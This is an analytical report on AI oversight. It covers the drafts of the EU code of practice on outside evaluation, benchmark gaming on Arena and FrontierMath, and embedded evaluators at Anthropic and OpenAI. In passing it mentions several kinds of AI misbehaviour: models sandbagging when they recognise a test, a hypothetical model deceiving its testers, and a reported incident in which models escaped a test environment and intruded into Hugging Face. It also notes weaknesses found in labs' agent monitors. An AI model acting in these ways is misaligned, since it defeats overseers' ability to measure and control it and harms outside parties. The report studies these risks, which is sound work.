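Under the final text, a developer must still list other risks that its model might pose, and non-discrimination is one of the examples it has to draw on. But if the developer concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, the chapter does not require it to test for discrimination. The second draft would have required every developer to look into this kind of risk, such as a model ranking job applicants lower if they have foreign names.

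The change can be defended on legal grounds. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants. The Act deals with recruitment software more directly in its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the EU has since postponed those rules, so the protection that might have justified a shorter list is not yet in force. The chairs did not state in their notes on the second draft whether developers had asked them to remove discrimination from the list.

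### When developers need outside evaluators

The rule on outside evaluation became much weaker in December 2024, then stronger again by July 2025.

| Version | Outside evaluation before release | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts, as appropriate | |
| December 2024 | Required for a risk only if the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to assess it | Looser and clearer |
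| March 2025 | Still included, with a separate category for "safely derived" models | Broadly similar |
| July 2025 | Required for every systemic risk unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator | Stricter and clearer |

The second draft gives an unusually open account of why the rule changed. Some participants wanted a stricter rule than the first draft's, while others wanted outside evaluation to be entirely voluntary. Developers in particular argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and that the evaluations could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared that the rule would in effect require them to get approval before releasing a model.

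The chairs gave developers part of what they wanted. They limited the cases in which a developer needed outside evaluators, and let a developer rely on its own assessment if it had looked for an evaluator in good faith and failed to find one. They also clarified that developers could reject an evaluator's recommendations if they recorded the disagreement in their report to the AI Office.

Developers did not get a voluntary rule, though. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), there had been discussions about removing the requirement for outside evaluation, but the final code made it mandatory. The exemption for models that add no risk also became harder to use. In December, a developer only needed "sufficient evidence". By July, a model had to meet three conditions for each risk:

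- the developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause harm, compared with the reference model;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks (standard tests) of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk;
- no known difference between the models could materially increase the risk.

A reference model has normally been through the code's full risk assessment, but it can also be a model released before the code was published. In either case, the developer must know enough about the model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

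The exemption makes sense for a slightly cheaper version of an existing model, since an evaluator would probably learn little from testing it again. But the final text also lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk. Suppose an outside evaluator assesses a model that scores 60 out of 100 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The developer then releases ten more models, each scoring one point higher than the last. If each model goes through the developer's own full assessment and becomes the reference for the next, the developer could reach 70 without another outside evaluation. The AI Office could object that the combined increase is material, but the code doesn't explicitly require developers to compare a model with the last one that outsiders tested.

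The other exemption covers developers that cannot find a suitable evaluator, a response to their complaint about a shortage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also notes that the number of qualified assessors may be a constraint. To use the exemption, a developer must start searching early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must also consider the lack of outside evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is stricter than in December, when the developer only had to explain why it had no outside evaluation. Still, a developer that offers low pay or awkward terms is less likely to attract suitable applicants.

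The final text, from July, was looser than the second draft, from December, in one respect. The draft required a developer without enough expertise to get outside help even if its model was similar to an existing one, but the final text made similarity alone enough for an exemption.

The code also defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. In April 2025, *Audit Cards* (2025) pointed out that the draft at the time seemed to require checks for conflicts of interest but not to require developers to describe them in their reports. If an evaluator earned a third of its income from one developer, the AI Office might want to know that before deciding how much weight to give the evaluator's findings.

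### How much access and time evaluators get

Outside evaluation is of little use if the evaluator has two days and can use only the same chatbot as the public. The code's rules on evaluators' access and time became more detailed with each version in the table.

| Version | What evaluators get before release | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | "Enough" time, access and computing power | |
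| December 2024 | The same, plus engineering support; developers also work towards giving more evaluators access to a model's inner workings | Stricter and clearer |
| July 2025 | Access to inner workings where appropriate and to the version with the fewest safeguards; for most evaluations, at least 20 business days is given as an example of enough time | Stricter and clearer |

The version with the fewest safeguards matters because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests. If the public version refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, an evaluator learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could give the explanation without its safeguards. If it could, someone who gets around the refusal, or steals the model and removes its safeguards, could obtain that explanation.

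Evaluators with access to a model's inner workings may see the raw scores it assigns to possible next words, its internal calculations and its written reasoning. This can help them notice, for example, that a model has recognised a test and is deliberately doing badly. Developers may limit such access out of a legitimate concern about theft of the model, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a developer refused access for security reasons or because of what the evaluator might find.

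The clearest number in these rules is 20 business days, although it is an example and not a fixed minimum. A developer that gives an evaluator a week would have to argue that a week was appropriate for that risk and method. Under the first draft, it could have called a week "enough" without arguing for it. Most of the other conditions still depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so the AI Office will have to decide what they mean.

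The rules on access after release became looser in some ways and stricter in others. The second draft proposed that outside evaluators get access within 30 days of a formal request and be able to publish their findings 60 days after notifying the developer. The final text sets no deadline for granting access, and developers choose the evaluators using criteria they publish. But access must be free and include the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days (about six weeks).

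The final text also dropped the second draft's numerical targets, which the chairs had called preliminary. For the highest level of risk, the draft suggested that:

- 80% of a developer's evaluations should use state-of-the-art methods;
- 50% of the evaluations used as evidence should have been reproduced;
- the engineering time spent on drawing out a model's full abilities should be 75% of the time spent on the company's largest project unrelated to safety.

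If a company's largest such project took 10,000 hours, it would have aimed to spend 7,500 hours finding out how dangerous its model could be. The AI Office could have checked that figure against the company's records. The final text instead requires developers to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. This requirement is closer to what matters, because 7,500 hours of poor work could miss a danger that a skilled attacker would find in 50. But it is harder to check, because someone has to judge how skilled those attackers are.

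The text also became simpler. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* lists 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final version has ten. The final text puts much of the detail, including the rules on outside evaluators, in appendices, so the smaller number doesn't show that the code became less strict.

### The dispute over privileged access

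On 30 April 2025, between the third draft and the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published a joint investigation of the drafting. They had interviewed insiders and analysed lobbying papers. The groups found that technology companies had more access to the drafters than others did. They concluded that these companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025).

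Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Euronews reports that the US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

The two groups also raised concerns about conflicts of interest in the drafting. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that in June they took these concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, saying the Commission had failed to respond.

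Neither the Commission nor the chairs seem to have published a detailed reply to the charge of privileged access. In July, the Commission described the code as the work of independent experts with input from a wide range of people. The chairs wrote that they had used feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and had made "difficult trade-offs". Neither statement explains why developers needed their own workshops or what they said there.

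The workshops were publicly known, since the second draft lists them among the main features of the process. They may also have been useful, because developers know how long it takes to prepare a version of a model without safeguards and which kinds of access could help someone steal the model. But civil society groups that were absent could not correct developers' claims about these things. Publishing minutes with trade secrets removed would have kept most of the benefit and let others reply.

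The changes to the text only partly support the campaigners. The list of risks became shorter, and exemptions from outside evaluation were added after developers objected to it. But developers failed to make outside evaluation voluntary, and the final rules on evaluators' access and time were in most respects stricter than those in the first draft. The groups published their investigation before the final text existed, so it could not account for the last changes. Their criticism may have helped bring about some of those changes.

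Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, better access would not prove capture. The strongest evidence of influence is the chairs' explanation of the December changes, which connects the developers' objections to specific exemptions. But the developers were right that there were few qualified evaluators, so the chairs could have agreed with them on the merits. The final text does not explain its changes, so it is harder to trace why the rule became stricter again.

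### Who signed and how the AI Office uses the code

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* reports that by 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, and that Meta refused. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that Meta and Chinese AI companies still had not signed.

Meta's refusal to sign shows a limit of the code, since companies can lobby against a clause during the drafting and then decline to sign the result. They still have to comply with the law, and a developer that uses its own method has to persuade the AI Office that the method is good enough. Signing is therefore partly a way to reduce legal uncertainty, but it does not guarantee that a developer is safe from enforcement. According to the first two drafts, following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

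The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to fix problems, impose fines and require a company to withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, infers from the requests that the office expects each company to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The code thus seems to have become a reference point even for companies that rejected it. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to evaluate models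 and reduce risks.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers, and concerns from businesses that build products on other companies' models. In 2025, the chairs had recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew that an evaluator had been given three days instead of 20 could report this to the office through the whistleblower channel.

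Some politicians want the office to do more. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. He called on the office to use its powers more actively.

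The AI Office does not appear to have published a decision on any developer's use of outside evaluators. Its first decisions could affect how strict the code is as much as the last rounds of drafting did. If the office accepts a one-week evaluation of a powerful new model without a good reason, other developers will probably treat 20 business days as optional.

### Technical standards for high-risk AI

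The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Companies will be able to show that they comply by following European technical standards. Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to the committee, many of whom work for companies that will have to apply the standards.

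Corporate Europe Observatory objected to this in January 2025, after finding that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. One reason for the imbalance is the cost of attending meetings, which can go on for years while a standard is written. A large company can pay an employee to attend them, while a charity may have one person covering all of AI policy. But, as with the commenters on psychiatric drug guidelines, industry's share of the seats does not show whether the standards are weak.

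*Regulating AI Agents* identifies the late standards as a key reason for the delay to the high-risk rules, most of which the EU had planned to apply from August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028.

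A company that sells recruitment software therefore gained 16 months without these duties, whatever the standards end up requiring. When a law depends on an unfinished assessment instrument, delay can reduce its coverage, as an exemption would. This does not mean that industry members slowed the work on purpose. Drafting technical standards for a new and fast-changing field is hard, and companies that wanted to prepare early were also disadvantaged by not knowing the requirements.

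The same issue could arise for general-purpose models. The first two drafts described the code as a bridge until European standards cover these models too. If a committee like JTC 21 writes those standards, developers' employees could help draft the rules on outside evaluation, instead of only commenting on what independent experts have written.

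## AI benchmarks that developers fund or test in advance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers or outsiders score AI models. Under the EU code of practice, benchmarks help decide whether a new model is similar enough to an older one to skip outside evaluation. Companies also quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, so a difference of a few points can affect sales and investment as well as regulation.

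Developers can influence a benchmark, or their scores on it, without breaking any rules. They can fund the benchmark, which may give them a say in what it tests. They can see the questions early and train a model on similar ones. They can also test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard that university researchers launched in 2023. Its questions change all the time because they come from the public. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores, which predict how often voters will prefer one model to another. Leaving ties aside, the formula is:

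chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the votes, and one that is 17 points ahead about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Arena's released data leaves out private tests, in which an unreleased model competes under a codename, so the researchers collected another 5,864 contests themselves between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it.

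The researchers traced 27 codenamed models to Meta in the period before the release of its Llama 4 models. They also found ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome.

The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private models, so they could not tell how much Meta had gained by testing so many. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions, which scored 1059 and 1097.

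Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer benefits from such noise if it can submit several copies and publish only the highest score.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1200, but each test is equally likely to give 1190 or 1210, depending on who happens to vote. A single test gives 1200 on average. If the developer tests two identical copies and publishes the better result, it publishes 1190 only when both copies score 1190, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is therefore ¾ × 1210 + ¼ × 1190 = 1205. With five copies it is about 1209, although the model is no better.

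Luck affects a model's Arena score less as the model receives more votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on *n* votes has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score among ten identical copies of a model, each with 3,000 votes, will be about 10 points too high on average. With 27 copies, it will be about 13 points too high, and with 50, about 14.

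The researchers estimated the effect of luck alone at 17.7 points for 50 copies, and Arena estimated it at about 11. The researchers' figure is higher because they used an approximation that runs somewhat high, so the two sides agree fairly closely.

The researchers and Arena's team disagree more about versions that differ in quality. In the researchers' main simulation, testing 20 different versions raised the best score by about 50 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's team had objected to an earlier form of this simulation because it combined the effect of luck with the effect of choosing a better model. The team argued that helping developers find their best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

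The arithmetic mostly supports Arena. If the true scores of the versions typically vary by 20 points and luck adds an error of 6.3 points, about 90% of the winning version's lead reflects voters' actual preferences. But a developer that can try 27 versions may outrank a rival that has better models on average and submits only one. The version that Arena's voters like best may also be worse at other things.

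The version of Llama 4 that Meta had listed on the leaderboard was, according to an Arena statement reproduced by Willison (2025), "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the version that the public could download to the leaderboard.

### Learning the questions from private tests

A developer with a model on Arena also receives the prompts that users send to that model. When Singh and colleagues increased their private models from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Having more prompts helps a developer because some recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

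To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They then compared the copies' answers with those of an older Meta model on 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against the older Meta model | Score on a general knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

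Training on Arena data made the model much better at Arena's kind of question but no better on a test of general knowledge. Arena objected that another AI model had judged the answers, so the result might not carry over to human voters. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but it does not explain why the model did not improve on the general knowledge test.

### What Arena changed

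The researchers made five main recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current rules.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
| --- | --- |
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which may also withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time per developer | Developers may test several versions, subject to Arena's capacity |
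| List every model that Arena retires | Arena keeps a public list |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | There are no such shares |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments |

Arena also changed how it labels scores. In its reply to the study, it promised to mark a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Its current rules apply a similar label, "preliminary", to every model that Arena tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has "enough" new votes, but the rules don't give a number, so outsiders cannot check whether Arena removed the label too soon.

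New votes reduce the effect of luck, and they do so faster if Arena drops the old ones. Suppose a score is 13 points too high after 3,000 private votes. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes and averages all 5,000, the score will still be about 8 points too high. If it counts only the new votes, the bias disappears. The rules do not specify which method Arena uses. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards from recent votes alone, but gives no reason.

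The two sides also disagree about whether access was fair. Arena pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It said large companies submit more models because they build more. Even so, a company that can afford to train 27 versions benefits most from a rule that is the same for everyone.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. If developers provide much of that money, Arena has a reason not to adopt rules they would dislike, such as a requirement to publish their bad scores.

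### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation. OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions for all but a held-out set of 50.

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but explained who owned the problems and who could see them only after critics raised the matter in January 2025.

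Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI acknowledges that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so the contract did not require this silence.

Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. A developer could keep such a promise and still benefit from access. If it noticed that many problems came from number theory, for example, it could buy more training data on that subject. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's result accurately. But in a comment quoted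 by The Decoder, he said Epoch AI could not "vouch for it" until it had run its own test of the model on the held-out problems.

OpenAI receives the wording of those 50 problems but not the solutions. If a model does much better on the other 250, it may have benefited from earlier access. If the two sets are equally difficult and a model solves 50% of the 250 but 30% of the 50, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But a gap of 5 percentage points could easily arise by chance, because 50 problems are too few to measure a small advantage. Because OpenAI has the questions, it could also ask its own mathematicians to solve the 50 problems.

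Under its published terms, Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. It needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or solutions to anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors cannot study them in the same way. OpenAI has also commissioned harder problems. Epoch AI has promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and access from the start, which addresses the secrecy but not the unequal access.

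OpenAI's money paid for a useful benchmark. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains why such funders are hard to find. Once models can solve the easy questions, only questions near the limit of their abilities can distinguish them, and few experts can write those. Everyone benefits from a good benchmark, but whoever pays for it receives only part of the benefit, so private companies spend too little on benchmarks.

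### When it pays to influence a benchmark

Esposito and Zhang also model a firm that tries to change how much each question counts:

ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λℓᵢaᵢⱼ

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ωⱼ | The weight of question *j* after firm *i* has tried to influence the benchmark |
| ωⱼ⁰ | The question's original weight |
| λ | How easily firms can influence the design (at zero, they cannot) |
| ℓᵢ | How much effort firm *i* puts into influencing it |
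| aᵢⱼ | Whether question *j* suits firm *i*'s strengths (here, 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't) |

The firm's payoff is the reward from its score, minus the cost of improving its model and tuning it to the benchmark, minus the cost of its influence. According to Proposition 5 in the paper, firms have more reason to seek influence when more depends on the score and when the design is easier to influence.

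Suppose firm A's model scores 90 on coding and 60 on writing, while firm B's scores 70 and 80. If each task has a weight of 0.5, both firms average 75. Firm A now puts in enough effort to make λℓᵢ equal 0.25, which raises the weight of coding to 0.75. The weights now total 1.25, so the benchmark's designers divide each by 1.25 to get 0.6 for coding and 0.4 for writing. Firm A's score rises to 78 and firm B's falls to 74, although neither model has changed.

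If each extra point is worth $2 million to firm A, it gains $6 million, so it would be willing to spend $4 million on influencing the designers. It would lose money if each point were worth only $1 million. It would also lose money if the designers were half as easy to influence, because the same effort would then give coding a weight of about 0.56 and firm A a score of 76.7, a gain worth about $3.3 million.

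Firm A may not need to mention weights. If the benchmark has 50 coding and 50 writing questions, the designers could add 25 coding questions, which would make coding 60% of the total. Esposito and Zhang think influence over which questions go in may be more common than changes to the weights. It is also harder to criticise, because adding good questions normally improves a test.

The original equation does not make the weights add up to one, so the example needs the extra division. The model also assumes that giving more weight to a firm's best subjects raises its score, whereas elsewhere in the paper the weights affect only how precise the scores are. Proposition 5 clearly states a plausible idea, but the paper has no data on how often firms act on it.

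A change that helps some developers may also be justified. In September 2026, Arena changed a score for how well models respond to correction. The old version gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time. Arena explained that the newest leading models need correcting less often, which the old score did not capture. The change favoured those models, but it also fixed a real fault, and nothing suggests that their developers asked for it. As with regulatory capture, knowing who gained from a change is not enough to show that they influenced it.

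As a remedy, the paper proposes keeping the current questions secret while publishing how the benchmark's organisers choose them, who governs the process and when they retire old questions. FrontierMath at first did the reverse with its sponsor, OpenAI, which could see most of the questions under an arrangement the public did not know about.

### A simulated evaluator that charges developers

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market to explore how benchmarks affect the companies and customers that rely on them. Six invented developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. An evaluator scores the developers' models, and funders, a regulator and the media react.

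In one experiment, the evaluator becomes a company that earns money from the developers it scores. The researchers assumed that:

- each developer can make up to 12 submissions per round (ten when a language model makes the decisions), and only the best one counts;
- each extra submission uses up some of the developer's research budget, although some developers get an allowance for this from a parent company;
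- developers that pay learn early, though imperfectly, which abilities a new benchmark rewards;
- private benchmark results appear at once instead of three rounds later, which gives the extra submissions their largest effect.

The researchers ran the experiment 30 times with developers that followed simple rules, and twice with language models making the developers' decisions. They compared the results with runs in which the evaluator did not charge.

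The researchers measured market concentration by adding up the squares of the developers' market shares, which gives 0.25 for four equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. With the simple rules, concentration rose by 0.041, but chance alone could produce a change that large about one time in five. With language models, it fell by 0.029 on average.

In both language-model runs, the gap between models' published scores and customers' satisfaction grew slightly. One developer, Apex, gained about eight percentage points of market share on average while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety. The researchers had expected charging to help developers that invested in safety. They think Apex gained because it was well placed to use the extra submissions.

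A simulation can show what follows from a set of assumptions, and it lets researchers change one rule while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with the real AI market. It can also show that a conclusion depends on a detail. Here, the effect on concentration changed direction depending on how developers made decisions.

Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. It cannot establish that real companies behave this way, and two runs can suggest the direction of the effects but not their size. Some of the results are also nearly built into the design. For example, if only the best of several noisy submissions counts, published scores will tend to rise further above what customers experience.

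Their main experiment produced a more surprising hypothesis, that holding back questions, as FrontierMath does, can sometimes widen the gap between scores and satisfaction. When the simulated evaluator made all 13 of its benchmarks private, the gap shrank on ten but grew on three. The private questions tested a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. A private medical benchmark, for instance, put less weight on knowledge and more on reasoning, which the simulated models were already good at, so their scores rose without the models becoming more useful to doctors. An evaluator that holds back questions should therefore check that they test the same abilities as the published ones.

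Arena could supply some of the evidence the simulation lacks by publishing the number of private tests each developer runs and the scores from those tests. Researchers could then compare each released model's private score with a score based only on later votes. If luck inflated the published results, scores should fall most for the developers that tested the most versions.

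## Frontier AI evaluators and the standards they work to

Anyone can run a benchmark on a released AI model, but outsiders need the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model or any model's training records. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, therefore usually choose the evaluator, which models it can examine and how long it has. The EU's code of practice restricts these choices for developers that sign it, but in the United States, companies have so far made them largely on their own.

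In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two companies went on to announce quite different terms.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

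Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator. METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited publication rights.

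OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators and gave each a particular job:

- Apollo Research is assessing whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.
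- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be useful to OpenAI, but it is a different service from an independent assessment.

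Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an evaluator's terms. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with Transluce's terms and with what OpenAI and the other evaluators have disclosed.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | A broad role that covers safety practices, incidents, models and training | A specific subject for each evaluator, which it investigates within agreed limits |
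| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment | METR took none for a study it did there this autumn, but got free use of models | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| Delay or veto | No veto over METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

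Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them beforehand. They can read the models' raw reasoning and run some of their own tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily and that the evaluators were credible.

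Under its terms, Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish findings only about released models, which could hide an important result. Suppose the internal model deceived its testers in 30 of 1,000 trials and the released model did so in two. The public report could include only the released model's figure. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, would see both figures, but customers and regulators would not.

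Apollo's terms restrict a different kind of evidence, namely what OpenAI staff tell it. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. But if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

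### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work at OpenAI for four months, looking at training, evaluations and the use of models inside the company. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that within three weeks Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

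If Meinke is right, OpenAI reduced what the assessment covered and the evidence behind it without changing the wording of Apollo's questions, so comparing the published questions before and after would not reveal the reduction.

Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, and it used that right to make this complaint. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken a report on part of one model's training for a report on OpenAI as a whole, though the right to complain doesn't give Apollo the missing records.

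### Whether access buys favourable findings

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to evaluate it again has a reason to be lenient. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the process and some of its judgment calls.

Anthropic's risk report concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

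The three METR researchers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR wrote its review under worse terms than it has now. It had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, although METR made minor changes after getting Anthropic's comments.

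The evaluator's agreement that the risk is low is weak evidence of bias, and its criticism of the company's evidence is stronger evidence of independence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that an evaluator is biased towards the company. A biased evaluator always agrees that the risk is low, while an independent one agrees 90% of the time, because the risk usually is low. Agreement then raises the chance of bias only to about 53%. If a biased evaluator would call the company's evidence far from adequate 10% of the time, and an independent one 40%, that criticism lowers the chance of bias from 53% to about 22%.

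One review can't settle the matter, partly because Anthropic could have used its veto to block a harsher review without outsiders necessarily knowing. But METR's other work supports the same conclusion. It also sent staff to attack the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and publicly reported finding new weaknesses at both companies.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from AI doing AI research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted the company's overall conclusion and disputed part of the case for it. An honest evaluator would do that if the risk was low and the evidence was poor, but so might one that wanted to be critical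 without causing too much trouble. Nobody will be able to tell which explanation is right until METR has to assess a high-risk model whose launch its report might delay.

Redactions may be a bigger problem than flattery. Alongside the second review, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about fifteen people and seen extensive internal data. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers had good reason to want that evidence, because METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate plausible. They at least know it was withheld, because METR had the right to disclose the redactions.

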